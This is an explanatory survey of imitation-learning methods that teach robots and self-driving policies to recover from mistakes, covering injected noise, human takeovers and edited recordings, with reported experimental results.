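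The robot succeeded in 49 percent of trials without noise, 79 percent with the weaker noise and 72 percent with the stronger. The weaker noise raised the success rate by 30 percentage points, which the paper describes in relative terms as an average gain of 62 percent over behaviour cloning. The team suggests that the stronger noise may have been too much for the supervisors, although the seven-point gap could be due to chance.

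Laskey, Powers and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robust Bed Making using Deep Imitation Learning with DART*, used the same kind of robot to pull a sheet over a half-size bed. The supervisor clicked on a camera image to show where the robot should grip the sheet, and the software shifted that point at random. After ten clean demonstrations, the team estimated the policy's errors and scaled the noise to about 30 pixels, the error they had seen in earlier experiments. The noise was wider horizontally because the policy located the sheet's corner less accurately in that direction.

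One network learned where to grip, and another learned to judge after each pull whether the robot should try again. Examples of failure were most useful for training the second network. Without noise, the supervisor failed only twice during data collection, and the network trained on this data judged the supervisor's pulls well but the robot's own pulls much less well. With noise, the supervisor failed 27 times. These failures were small enough to fix, so the sheet still covered 98 percent of the bed on average at the end of a demonstration. Retrying added about 30 seconds to each demonstration, or at most 25 minutes across all 50.

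Averaged over ten trials, the policy trained with noise covered 98 percent of an ordinary bed, and the one trained without it covered 92 percent. With unfamiliar toys and household objects on the sheet, the figures were 95 percent and a little under 80. The larger gain therefore came in a test of coping with visual clutter, which is a different skill from recovering after a bad pull. The noise may have helped with both, since it also gave the networks a greater variety of images.

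### When undirected noise is enough

DART has to measure a policy before it can set the noise, so collection and training must alternate. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simpler procedure can prevent errors from compounding exponentially. Half of the demonstrations are clean, and during the other half the software adds noise with a fixed strength and no preferred direction. The expert records all the demonstrations before training starts and is not consulted again.

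Their theorem bounds the gap between the learner's run and the expert's:

gap ≤ C × T × E / σ².

E is the policy's error on the mixed demonstrations, σ is the size of the largest disturbance, and C is a constant that depends on the task. Both the gap and E are sums of squared errors over the run. For a given E, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the errors of a learner trained only on clean recordings can grow exponentially.

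The most important condition is that the expert can recover from small disturbances. More precisely, if two runs start slightly apart and the expert controls both, they must converge at a steady rate. The dynamics, the expert and the learned policy must also be smooth, meaning that their response to a small change in the situation varies gradually. Finally, σ must stay below a limit that depends on this smoothness. Up to that limit, more noise is better, and doubling σ divides the bound by four if E stays the same.

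The noise does not have to resemble the learner's errors, because both enter the system through the commands. If a small mistake in one command would take the robot far off course, so will a small disturbance to that command, and the expert will have to demonstrate the correction. Where mistakes die out by themselves, disturbances do too, and the learner needs fewer examples. The recordings therefore concentrate on the errors that grow fastest, without anyone having to identify them first.

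The clean half is necessary because the effects of noise don't average out even when the noise does. A car that points ten degrees away from the road's direction makes about 1.5 percent less forward progress, whether it points left or right, so disturbed runs fall behind clean ones on average. A policy trained only on disturbed runs sees too little of the path it is meant to follow. Zhang and colleagues prove that on some tasks this leaves an error that no algorithm is likely to avoid and that grows with the fourth power of the noise. Including clean runs avoids this problem and allows much stronger noise.

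On HalfCheetah, training on a single batch of demonstrations with strong enough noise worked as well as DAgger and DART. On the simulated humanoid, plain noise was more reliable than either. Poor behaviour from its early policies could hurt DAgger, and overly aggressive noise shaping could hurt DART. The proportion of noise-free demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

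This fits with the finding that noise with random covariances did as well as DART. The disturbances of about 0.4 that worked on HalfCheetah were less than half the size of the isotropic noise that failed in the earlier experiments. However, the experts in these simulations were programs that responded instantly and always in the same way. The smoothness condition is also doubtful for much of what robot hands do, because a one-millimetre shift can determine whether a finger touches an object. Zhang and colleagues caution that undirected noise may be a poor choice for highly dexterous robots.

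### Steering noise in driving data

Fresh noise at every step has little effect on a car because the nudges mostly cancel out. On average, ten independent nudges move the car only about a third as far as ten nudges of the same size in one direction. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, therefore used triangular pulses, which build up and then fade, to imitate a car gradually drifting out of its lane.

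In one recorded example, the noise pushed the car to the right for about a second before the driver began to steer against it, and the correction took another second and a half. Training used only the driver's steering, not the noise, so these examples do not teach the network to swerve. But during that first second, the label for a drifting car is whatever the driver was doing before noticing the drift, which may teach the network to react late.

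The team recorded two hours of human driving in a simulated town, but only about 12 minutes contained noise. They tested the policy on 50 routes in that town and 50 in a second town it had not seen. They also recorded another two hours of driving a one-fifth scale truck around a residential area.

| | Without steering noise | With steering noise |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed, training town | 56% | 88% |
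| Routes completed, new town | 22% | 64% |
| Human interventions per circuit, truck | 8.67 | 0.67 |
| Turns missed, truck | 24.4% | 0% |

Both policies also trained on images from two extra cameras, one pointing to each side, which were similar to Pomerleau's shifted images. The team had found that these images alone did not make the policy robust enough. Few methods of collecting recoveries have produced such large gains from 12 minutes of driving, though the team found driving against strong noise "quite exhausting".

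Later projects have mostly avoided disturbing a human driver. *End-to-End Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-Learning* (2024) keeps the steering noise but has the simulator's autopilot drive, for 100 ten-minute episodes. Other projects disturb the data instead: *PlanT 2.0* (2025) slightly shifts and rotates the car's recorded position, while *RAP* (2025) moves the whole recorded path and redraws the scene from the new viewpoint. *SimScale* (2025) puts the car in a disturbed position within a reconstruction of a real scene and has a program work out how to continue from there.

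Disturbances in driving data can serve purposes other than teaching recovery. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a system that disturbed its simulated expert to get a greater variety of routes. The system's developers had to account for this when they assessed how well the policy recovered from deviations.

### How far small disturbances reach

The noise must be weak enough that the demonstrator still succeeds, so the recoveries begin close to the normal path. Laskey and colleagues count this as an advantage because it keeps the robot out of dangerous situations, but it also means the learner sees no recoveries from worse mistakes. A few millimetres of noise may leave a plug beside its socket but will hardly ever make a robot pick up the wrong cable. Zhang and colleagues' theorem has a similar limit, since it depends on the learner already following the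 expert closely.

The effect of the noise depends on how much of the robot's movement a single command controls. In the bed-making experiment, one command determined an entire grasp, so a shift of a few centimetres could make the grasp fail completely and lead to a second attempt. When a robot receives ten commands a second, each disturbance changes only a small part of a movement.

In simulation, the disturbances can be much larger. *ARSTAG* (2026), a system that generates robot demonstrations, either knocks the arm out of position, or makes a grasp fail and moves the object. A program with full knowledge of the simulated scene then plans a way to finish the task, and the software keeps only the successful continuations as training data. This is closer to staging a failure than to adding noise, but in both cases the learner should copy the recovery and not the disturbance.

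### The person at the controls

DART's theoretical advantage over cloning depends on noise not changing how the demonstrator acts, and Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true of people. A person may grip the controls more tightly, overcorrect or slow down. People also need time to react. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Robotic Data Inoculation* that operators could hardly respond when the disturbance changed direction too often, so the researchers kept each disturbance constant for half a second.

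Their experiments compare clean demonstrations, random noise and a disturbance that a second policy learns to produce. Three operators used a robot arm to push a USB-C plug through a tight hole, balance two cubes on top of a third, and remove a keycap from a keyboard. The table gives the success of policies trained by behaviour cloning, averaged over five to nine separate rounds of data collection.

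| Task | Clean | Random noise | Learned disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Cubes | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Keycap | 63% | 69% | 72% |

The standard errors are three to nine points, so random noise probably helped with the cable but made no clear difference to the other two tasks. It made the cube task harder for the operators, whose own success rate fell from 58 to 45 percent. Many of their corrections on that task came after they had released the cubes, when precision no longer mattered.

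The learned disturbance comes from a policy that trains during data collection to help the operator succeed. At first the policy is bad at helping and the operator has to correct its mistakes, but it gradually improves. Li, Zhou and colleagues expect these mistakes to resemble those of the robot's eventual policy, because both policies learn from the same data. With this disturbance, most corrections on the cubes came while the operator was placing and releasing them, which is when nearly all failures occur.

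These results suggest that the direction of the disturbance matters more in delicate work than it did for the simulated walkers. But the comparison does not isolate direction, because on the cable and cube tasks the learned disturbance could be up to twice as large as the random noise. On the keycap task, where both had the same limit, the cloned policies performed about the same. The team did not test DART, whose noise would also have favoured some directions over others.

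Another solution is to leave the person alone and add the noise later. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) estimates from the policy which disturbances would be useful, applies them to recorded states and generates paths back to the expert's route. Its experiments used a planning program instead of a human expert, so they do not measure how much working undisturbed would help people. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) describes a method that learns which observations and actions go together in the demonstrations and generates new pairs, so nobody has to design the noise or record anything extra.

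### When noise leads to more noise

DART treats every difference between the policy and the demonstrator as the learner's error. This works well if the demonstrator is consistently good. But if some demonstrations are better than others, the policy learns something close to their average and so differs from all of them. DART then increases the noise, which makes the demonstrations worse and the differences larger.

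Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues (2022), in *Disturbance-injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement*, observed this with a simulated excavator that had to clear an area of soil in three scoops. Half of the demonstrations aimed for the right depth of about one metre, and the rest were too shallow. DART's noise grew with each round until the excavator oscillated dangerously and drifted off course. This did not happen when DART received only the good demonstrations.

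Their solution is to weight each demonstration by how well it achieved the task, measured here by how much soil it moved. The weights are used both to train the policy and to estimate the noise. As a simplified example, suppose one demonstration digs to 1.0 metre and another to 0.5. With equal weights, the policy learns to dig to 0.75 metres, which is 0.25 from each demonstration, so the estimated error variance is 0.0625. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it learns to dig to 0.95 metres and the weighted variance falls to 0.0225. The policy is closer to the good demonstration, and the next demonstrator faces less noise.

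In simulation, the weighting stopped the noise from growing, and the policy dug almost as well as the good demonstrations. It also improved faster than DART did with the good demonstrations alone, so the poor ones were still somewhat useful. Two people then used joysticks to operate a scale-model excavator, with plastic beads as soil. The weighted method again matched the good demonstrations and did better than DART and plain cloning. But the team tested each final policy only three times and told the operators to dig badly in half of their demonstrations. Ordinary human inconsistency may be harder to sort out with a single score. Weighting also doesn't help a skilled operator who finds the noise tiring.

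DART also doesn't help when demonstrators disagree for good reasons. Someone clearing two boxes off a table can start with either one equally well, but a policy that averages the two choices may move toward the space between the boxes. DART would count the difference as error and add noise. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (Oh, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with a policy that can represent several good actions in the same situation and estimates the noise around each. In table-clearing experiments, in simulation and on a real robot arm, this policy performed better and more safely than methods that allowed only one good action or left out the noise.

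## Taking over when the learner goes wrong

Staging and noise both require a person to handle trouble that the learner might get into later. A more direct approach is to let the learner act until it gets into trouble, then record a person correcting the problem. Every failure in the data then occurs naturally. But developers need a working policy before they can start, and someone has to be present while the learner makes mistakes.

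### Labelling the learner's states

Most of these methods descend from DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues proposed as a remedy for the quadratic growth of errors. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task while the software records every state it visits.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those states.
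4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and the next policy trains on the whole collection.

After repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, the developers keep whichever policy does best in validation.

Suppose the learner lets a car drift towards the kerb. The learner stays in control, so the car keeps drifting, and the expert labels each new image "steer left". As with noise injection, only the expert's commands serve as labels, so the next policy isn't trained to copy the learner's mistake.

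Early in training, a learner can perform so badly that it spends most of its time in states a better policy would never reach. DAgger therefore has an optional setting in which the expert's action replaces the learner's at random steps, less often with each round. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the expert controls the first round and the learner controls the rest, often worked best.

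DAgger also fills a gap in the theory. The earlier bound of uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over, gives no way of achieving a low error rate in the states the learner visits. Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds (roughly in proportion to u × T), at least one of DAgger's policies has an extra cost of at most

uTε_N + a constant.

Here ε_N is the average error, across all the rounds, of the single policy that best fits the states collected. If u stays small, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the task, T. But the proof requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have, and the guarantee is weak when mistakes are hard to undo. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the bound again grows quadratically.

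### Letting the person decide when to step in

A person, unlike a program, may not know what they would do in a given state without trying. Drivers steer partly by watching how the car responds to the last movement of the wheel. If the learner has control, the car doesn't respond when the driver turns the wheel. If control switches back and forth at random, the car responds to only some movements, which feels like a delay in the steering. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) compares this with pilots who make an aircraft oscillate by overcorrecting as they try to steady it. Labels recorded this way may differ a good deal from how the person would normally drive.

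In human-gated DAgger, the person decides who is in control. The policy runs until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Training uses the original demonstrations and the person's actions during these takeovers, but none of the policy's own actions.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started from a policy trained on 10,000 labelled steps and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the policy trained on takeovers improved faster and more steadily than those trained by DAgger or on further demonstrations, judging by how often each hit a car or left the road. DAgger's policies became erratic in the later rounds, when the learner had control more often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent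 delay in the steering spoiled the labels.

They also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. The driver took over by turning the wheel and gave control back by pressing a button, while a separate safety driver watched the vehicle.

This arrangement is weak because its data depend on what the person notices. The person does not label a state that looks fine, even if the policy is about to act badly in it. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method does not suit tasks in which people cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

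The timing of takeovers is useful information in itself. The policy in these experiments was a group of neural networks, and the software logged how much their outputs differed each time the driver took over. A state counts as risky for the finished policy if the outputs differ by more than the average of the last quarter of these readings.

### Back up, finish the step, then stop

Without rules to follow, people who take over mostly push the task forward. On a simulated assembly task, Hu and colleagues found that ordinary takeovers contained at least three frames of correction for every frame of recovery, and about ten in later rounds. Their method, RaC, gives the operator two rules to increase the share of recovery.

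The first rule is to recover before correcting. In the shirt-hanging task, for example, the operator has to back the hanger away to a familiar position before inserting it again. The software helps the operator find such positions by overlaying the camera image with a heat map of where the grippers were during the first set of demonstrations.

The second rule is to end the episode as soon as the interrupted step is complete, even if the shirt is not yet on the rack. If the robot carried on, it would start the next step from a state that the operator had partly produced and that the robot might never reach on its own. Hu and colleagues prefer to spend the time on another attempt from the beginning. In simulation, this rule improved success for a given amount of data, even when operators were free to correct the robot however they liked.

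The operator takes over by holding down a button on a virtual-reality controller. While the button is held, the gripper follows the operator's hand movements from its current position, so the operator doesn't have to line up the controller with it first. Releasing the button returns control to the policy.

After each round, a new policy trains on all the demonstrations and takeovers so far, together with any runs the robot finished unaided. The training data excludes the robot's own actions from runs that needed help. The training objective is ordinary imitation, so any improvement comes from the data.

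### What another attempt is worth

Suppose each attempt to insert the hanger succeeds 60 percent of the time, and after a failed attempt the robot gets back to a familiar position 90 percent of the time. Its chance of success within three attempts is

0.6 + (0.4 × 0.9) × 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.9)² × 0.6 ≈ 0.89.

The robot is no better at inserting a hanger on any single attempt, but because it now retries, it fails on about one shirt in nine instead of two in five. The difference is larger on a long task. With five such steps in a row, a robot that never retries finishes about 8 percent of its runs (0.6⁵), while one that makes up to three attempts at each step finishes about 57 percent.

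Hu and colleagues argue that recovery is also easier to learn than the step itself. The hanger can be almost anywhere above the table before the insertion, but has to be inside the collar afterwards. Backing away therefore takes less precision than going in, and a policy may learn it from fewer examples.

They add that the chance of never succeeding falls exponentially with the number of retries, but this is true only if recovery always works. If each attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time and recovery works 90 percent of the time, unlimited attempts raise the success rate to only 0.6/(1 − 0.4 × 0.9), or about 94 percent. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. If the robot can handle 60 percent of shirts and always misjudges the collar on the rest, retrying won't help with those.

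### Five hours of data against 89

RaC's policy, trained on five hours of data, completed the whole shirt-hanging task in 78.3 percent of trials. ALOHA Unleashed had earlier reached 75 percent on a similar task after training on 5,345 demonstrations, or about 89 hours of data.

The three-point difference in success means little, because Hu and colleagues ran only 60 trials, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 66 to 87 percent. The difference in hours is much larger but also uncertain. The 89 hours is an estimate that assumes one minute per demonstration. The earlier system used a different robot and a different neural network, and it also trained on 3,313 demonstrations of a messier version of the task. RaC's data budget leaves out the runs that the robot finished unaided, although RaC trained on them and someone had to supervise them.

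Hu and colleagues also compared methods on their own robot. On shirt-hanging, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting more demonstrations, far less than the nearly eighteenfold difference in hours. It also did better than takeovers without the two rules, both on the real tasks and in simulation. RaC improved more steeply as data accumulated, so its advantage over demonstrations might have grown with more data. The twofold figure is still safer to rely on than the eighteenfold one, because it comes from a comparison within one laboratory on one robot.

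The trained policies did retry. In the simulated task, RaC's successful runs took longer than those of the other policies because they included recoveries. A policy trained only on complete demonstrations also had one unusually long success, but in that run the arms kept pushing with excessive force until the part went in.

Across rounds of training, policies that made more recoveries in their successful runs also succeeded more often. Hu and colleagues compare this with language models that do better when they reason for longer. But each round added data of every kind, so the policies may also have improved at the steps themselves, and the correlation does not show how much of the gain came from retrying.

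### Better recovery, worse ordinary performance

Success rates measured only from a normal start cannot distinguish a policy that recovers well from one that makes fewer mistakes. Li and colleagues built a benchmark, FailPoint-X, that measures these two abilities separately. It uses a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The same trained copy of the model produced all the failures and was the starting point for every later policy.

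In this study, an annotator marked the stretch of each failed run in which the failure began, and the software restored the simulation at ten random moments within that stretch. The operator, who did not choose when to take over, tried to complete the task from each moment, repeating the attempt if it did not work. This produced 2,320 recoveries for training.

The policies then faced failures they had not trained on. They had three attempts at each, with a limit of 1,200 control steps, or one minute. The recovery figures below cover the three easiest of the five difficulty levels, and the other figures cover all five. The strict limit is 1.1 times the average length of a demonstration.

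| Further training | Recovery from failures | Success from a normal start | Normal start, strict time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| Ordinary demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Takeovers | 51.9% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Half takeovers, half demonstrations | 45.3% | 27.5% | 2.7% |

Every policy that received further training had the same number of updates, so the gain in recovery did not come from training for longer. The policy trained on takeovers also recovered from some failures that the original policy never recovered from. On these 154 failures, it succeeded in 46.8 percent of attempts, compared with 3.7 percent after more training on demonstrations. The benefit varied greatly between tasks. Recovery rose from 12.5 to 86.1 percent when the robot had to stand two books on a shelf, but did not improve when it had to put away a wine bottle and close a drawer.

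Li and colleagues partly explain the loss of ordinary performance. People had recorded the original demonstrations with virtual-reality controllers, but the operator recorded the takeovers with a SpaceMouse, a knob-like 3D mouse whose settings limited the size of each movement. In the demonstrations, about a fifth to a quarter of the movement commands along each axis exceeded that limit. The policy learned to move as slowly as the operator had. Its typical successful run from a normal start lasted 1.77 times as long as an average demonstration, while the original policy took about as long as the demonstrations.

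Slow movement probably does not explain the whole loss. Nearly three-quarters of the policy's runs from a normal start reached the one-minute limit, and Li and colleagues cannot tell how many of those were slow rather than stuck. Between 800 and 1,200 steps, success rose only from 11.2 to 14.0 percent, so a longer limit seems unlikely to have closed the 30-point gap. The takeovers also began partway through the task, so the policy may have got worse at the opening moves. Mixing in demonstrations would help with both problems because they show complete runs at full speed.

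A single author, who knew the hypotheses, carried out every takeover and marked every failure. The study covers one original policy, one training run for each method, and only simulated robots. The size of the loss could therefore depend heavily on one operator's equipment and habits.

In other studies, including the tabletop experiments by Ge and colleagues, adding recoveries to the training data improved ordinary performance. Hu and colleagues also found that success from a normal start improved over successive rounds. They trained each policy on demonstrations, takeovers, and the robot's complete unaided runs, so the data always included plenty of good openings. Their operators used the same kind of controller for demonstrations and takeovers, so the two probably did not differ much in speed.

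The proportion of demonstrations is therefore only one of several differences, and an even mixture did not prevent the loss in Li and colleagues' study. Gains in ordinary performance can also be hard to explain. Li and colleagues point out that *LIBERO-RECOVER* tested mixtures of recoveries and demonstrations but had no control policy given the same amount of extra training on demonstrations alone.

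### Showing how to avoid the mistake

A takeover starts after something has gone wrong, so it may teach the robot to repair a mistake but not to avoid one. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drops an object while carrying it. The correction shows the robot how to pick the object up again, but the more important lesson is how to carry it without dropping it.

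In Ankile and colleagues' method, the operator first completes the correction, then resets the scene to how it was at the start of the failed run and demonstrates the whole task. They call this a counterfactual demonstration. If the robot only needed a nudge because it was stuck or slightly misaligned, the operator skips the reset and full demonstration, because the correction already shows the right action.

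In the retry calculation, raising the success rate of each attempt from 60 to 80 percent lifts the chance of succeeding within three attempts from 89 to 97 percent. Making recovery perfect instead lifts it only to 94 percent, which suggests why avoiding mistakes matters. Avoidance is also the only protection against mistakes that nobody can undo, such as knocking an object off the table.

Restarting from the same arrangement also focuses the operator's time on arrangements where the robot needs help. One of their policies succeeded in 86 percent of trials, but 95 percent of its failures came from a quarter of the possible starting arrangements. A demonstration from a random arrangement would therefore usually show this robot something it could already do. Each new round of data collection returns to arrangements where the policy failed in its last test, beginning with the failures that came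 earliest in the task. The remaining episodes use arrangements as far as possible from any the operator has already tried.

Ankile and colleagues compared this approach with human-gated DAgger on three real tasks: inserting a pen into a holder with about a millimetre to spare, placing a nut on a peg, and pressing a cable into two clips. Both methods had the same number of supervised episodes. By the last round, the new approach was ahead by 34, 10 and 16 percentage points. But it also used a value function, trained on both failures and successes, to choose among the policy's candidate actions, so the gains can't all be attributed to whole-task demonstrations.

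A separate comparison measured the effect of these demonstrations alone. On the pen task, the policy trained with them succeeded in 38 percent of trials after one round, compared with 14 percent for the policy trained without them. After two rounds, the figures were 47 and 48 percent, respectively. On the nut task, the policy trained with them led by 6 percentage points after one round and 14 after two, but the lead had largely disappeared by the third or fourth. Most of these figures come from roughly 50 trials, so only the first gap on the pen task is clearly larger than chance would explain.

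Whole-task demonstrations therefore seem most useful early on, when the policy cannot yet do the task properly from difficult starting positions. In these tests, they did not raise the final success rate, but they helped the robot reach it sooner, and they replaced other episodes rather than adding to the total.

Ankile and colleagues disagree with Hu and colleagues about adding the robot's own successful actions to the human recordings. When Ankile and colleagues added them in a simulated task, success fell by 3.4 points (95 percent interval 0.2 to 6.5). Hu and colleagues include only complete runs that needed no help, which may be safer, but neither study compares the two options directly.

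Useful work still got done during data collection. With an operator ready to step in, the human and robot together completed 98 percent of 1,009 collection episodes on the real tasks, even though many started from arrangements chosen to be difficult.

### Takeovers in a fleet of robots

Companies now collect takeovers from robots that share a single policy. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 two-armed robots that restocked groceries, brewed tea, mixed cocktails, made juice and packed shoes. The robots acted by themselves, and an operator could step in when a run needed correcting. Data from every run, with or without help, went to a central computer, which updated the policy by reinforcement learning and sent it back to the robots.

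After four hours, which came to about 60 hours of robot time, the policy's average score across eight tasks was 0.95. On the four long tasks, which took three to five minutes each, it scored 0.91. On these tasks, a policy trained only on demonstrations scored 0.68, one trained with a version of human-gated DAgger scored 0.73, and one trained with RECAP scored 0.77. RECAP, the method behind the robot model π*0.6, gives the policy a rating of each recorded action during training.

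On the long tasks, each step earned one point if the robot completed it cleanly and half a point if it needed a retry, so these scores are not quite success rates. This scoring favours a policy that avoids mistakes over one that recovers from them, so it may understate how much recovery helps the robot finish the job.

The comparison also does not show how much the takeovers contributed, because Wang and colleagues' policy learned from both successful and failed runs, while their version of human-gated DAgger learned only from successful ones. Before the robots started work, the policy had also trained on recordings of people deliberately exploring ways to fail. The system therefore combines takeovers with something close to staged failures, and the published comparisons do not separate their effects.

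Some fleets learn without human corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots whose operators record whether each run succeeded and reset the scene, but never show the robot what it should have done. Extra robots can also speed up learning by providing more varied experience. In *SOP* (2026), a system for training a shared policy on several robots at once, using four robots instead of one raised the success rate after three hours from 80.5 to 92.5 percent.

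This kind of learning works best if the policy already succeeds fairly often. In Ankile and colleagues' simulations, methods that included human help improved far more than those in which the robot learned only from its own attempts. One reinforcement-learning method reached 84 percent success when the starting positions varied little, but never succeeded when they varied widely. A related method that allowed human takeovers reached 94 percent in the easier setting but only 2 percent in the harder one. The fleets started from policies already trained on demonstrations or other robot data, so they had successes to build on.

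## Editing recordings to show errors that never happened

A person does the task well, and software alters the recording so that it appears to begin from an error. Unlike takeovers, this method doesn't require a working policy or a person standing by while the policy fails.

The software has to invent what the system would have observed from the wrong position and what it should do next. The original recording helps with the observation, since a road looks much the same from a metre to the right. It is less useful for choosing the action because the demonstrator was never in that position, so the action has to come from a rule.

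### Fourteen extra images and a steering rule

Pomerleau used such a rule to train ALVINN. For each camera image, the software made 14 more showing the view if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side and pointing up to 6 degrees away from its true direction. Because he knew the camera's position relative to the ground, the software could use perspective geometry to calculate where each patch of road should appear in the new image.

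The steering rule assumed that the driver was heading for a point a fixed distance ahead. For each altered image, it computed the turn that would bring the displaced van to that same point. If the van follows a circular arc, the radius of the turn is

r = D² / (2d),

where D is the straight-line distance to the point and d is how far the point lies to the side of the van's heading.

Suppose the driver is going straight towards a point 20 metres ahead. If the software shifts the van one metre to the right, the point is one metre to the left of the van's heading, and the rule gives a left turn with a radius of about 200 metres. If the software also rotates the van 6 degrees to the right, the point is about 3.1 metres to the left, and the radius drops to 65 metres. When the driver is already steering into a bend, the target point lies on the bend, so the label combines the driver's turn with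 the correction.

The altered images also added variety. ALVINN trained on a set of 200 examples, and in each cycle the original image and its 14 variants replaced 15 older examples with similar steering directions, so the set kept examples of sharp turns even on a long straight road. An earlier version of ALVINN had learned from 1,200 artificial road scenes, which took about six hours of computing to generate. More complicated roads would have required a far more complicated scene generator, but the new method only required a person to drive down them.

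### The smeared pixels

A shifted view includes some ground that the camera never captured, so the software has to fill it in. Pomerleau's 1993 paper describes software that at first did this by copying the nearest visible pixel, which left smears in the altered images. The smears depended on how the software had shifted the view, so they indicated the correct steering direction, and the network learned to rely on them instead of the road. This was useless when the network drove, because real camera images have no smears.

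Pomerleau then used a more realistic fill, which extended the image along the van's direction of travel, the direction in which road edges and lane markings run. On 100 test images, the average steering error fell 37 percent, from 3.5 to 2.2 units.

Driving on more roads would have weakened ALVINN's reliance on the roadside ditch, because ditches are not always on the right. More driving does not weaken a learner's reliance on an editing artefact, because the software adds the artefact to every new recording in the same way.

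### From ALVINN to DAVE-2

NVIDIA returned to the method with DAVE-2, a much larger network that steered a car on public roads. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras recorded real views from off-centre positions, and software simulated the other shifts and all the rotations. It drew their sizes from a bell curve twice as wide as the variation the team had measured in human driving. The label for each shifted or rotated image was the steering that would return the car to the right position and direction within two seconds.

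On a typical local drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98 percent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. The team did not report results for a version trained without the altered images, so this figure doesn't show how much those images contributed.

A later account of the project, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), gives a better indication. Before the team had a car that a computer could steer, they tested the network on a small wheeled robot on a bicycle path. The network had trained on shifted images but not on rotated ones, and the robot drove a few tens of metres before drifting off. After the team added rotations, the robot stayed on the path. The trial was informal, but it suggests that a network can learn to correct one kind of small error without learning to correct another that usually accompanies it.

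The software generated the new views by treating everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted poles, trees and other cars. In 2016 the team thought the distortions were not a big problem for training.

### Better scores, worse driving

The team tested each new network on recorded drives, altering every frame to show the view from wherever the network had steered. Scores on this test kept improving, but driving on real roads became less stable, so by mid-2019 the team had reason to change its mind.

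Some lane-change recordings that had got into the test by accident provided a clue. On these, networks trained only to stay in their lane changed lanes perfectly. They were steering towards the position where the image was least distorted, which was wherever the human driver had been. The test used the same image transformation as the training data, so it rewarded this behaviour and could not expose it.

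Bojarski and colleagues measured the problem by having a person drive the same highway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A network that follows the road should steer to the same position in both replays, while one that follows the distortions will stay on the human's side. If the human was one metre from the centre each time and the network ends up half a metre from it on the same side, the network scores 50 percent. The team's networks often scored higher.

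The team fixed the problem by changing the labels. The correct response had always been to return to the human's path, so an undistorted image meant that no correction was needed. The team replaced that path with the centre of the lane, marked by hand. Human drivers typically stray from the centre by about 20 centimetres, so an undistorted image could now require a correction, and the distortions became a less reliable guide to the correct response. Scores fell below 5 percent, and the networks drove very well on the road.

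Making the images look more realistic might not have been enough. The team saw the same behaviour with artificial scenes that really were flat, so the networks were apparently using traces too subtle for people to see. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) instead add noise inside the network to limit how much information about each image can reach the part that chooses the steering, which leaves less room for subtle traces.

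Goff and colleagues at the driver-assistance company comma.ai also tested altered recordings. A policy that steered through them during training settled into a good lane position in all 24 simulated tests, compared with five for a policy trained on the original recordings. Only the first policy practised on its own mistakes, so the editing may not explain the whole difference. The second policy was slightly better at predicting the paths in held-out recordings, so a test of prediction alone would have ranked it higher even though it drove worse.

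### Moving the car on a drawing

In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo's Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) gave the driving network drawings of the scene from above instead of photographs. A separate system made the drawings from sensor data, showing other road users as boxes. Software can move the car in such a drawing and redraw the scene without the distortion that comes from altering a photograph.

To create an error, the software took a short stretch of recorded driving, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, and turned the car there by up to 60 degrees. It then fitted a smooth curve from the original start, through the new midpoint, to the original end. The midpoint represented the present, so the network learned to produce the second half of the curve, which led back to the recorded path.

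The team discarded curves that were too tight to drive but kept some that hit another vehicle or left the road. Extra penalties during training taught the network to avoid both outcomes. Each altered example had a tenth of the weight of a real one, so that the network would not learn to drive erratically.

The training data covered about 60 days of driving. To test recovery, Bansal and colleagues ran 20 variations of a simulation in which the car approached a bend off-centre and at an angle. The model trained without altered examples never recovered. Every model trained with altered examples recovered in the half of the variations with lower starting speeds. The two models that also recovered at the higher speeds were trained with the extra penalties and less emphasis on imitation.

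The model that never recovered had done well in simple tests of stopping at signs and lights and following lanes, so those tests did not reveal its weakness. The comparison is strong evidence that invented errors can teach recovery, at least from the same kind of error. Bansal and colleagues also used their final model to drive a real car, but did not repeat the full comparison there.

The altered examples were less useful when the original path was blocked, because they taught the car to return to that path. In another test, a parked car stood on the right shoulder of a two-way street. With altered examples added to plain imitation, the simulated car still hit the parked one about half the time. The collision rate fell to 10 percent only in a model that had the extra penalties and ignored the human's path in a random half of its training examples.

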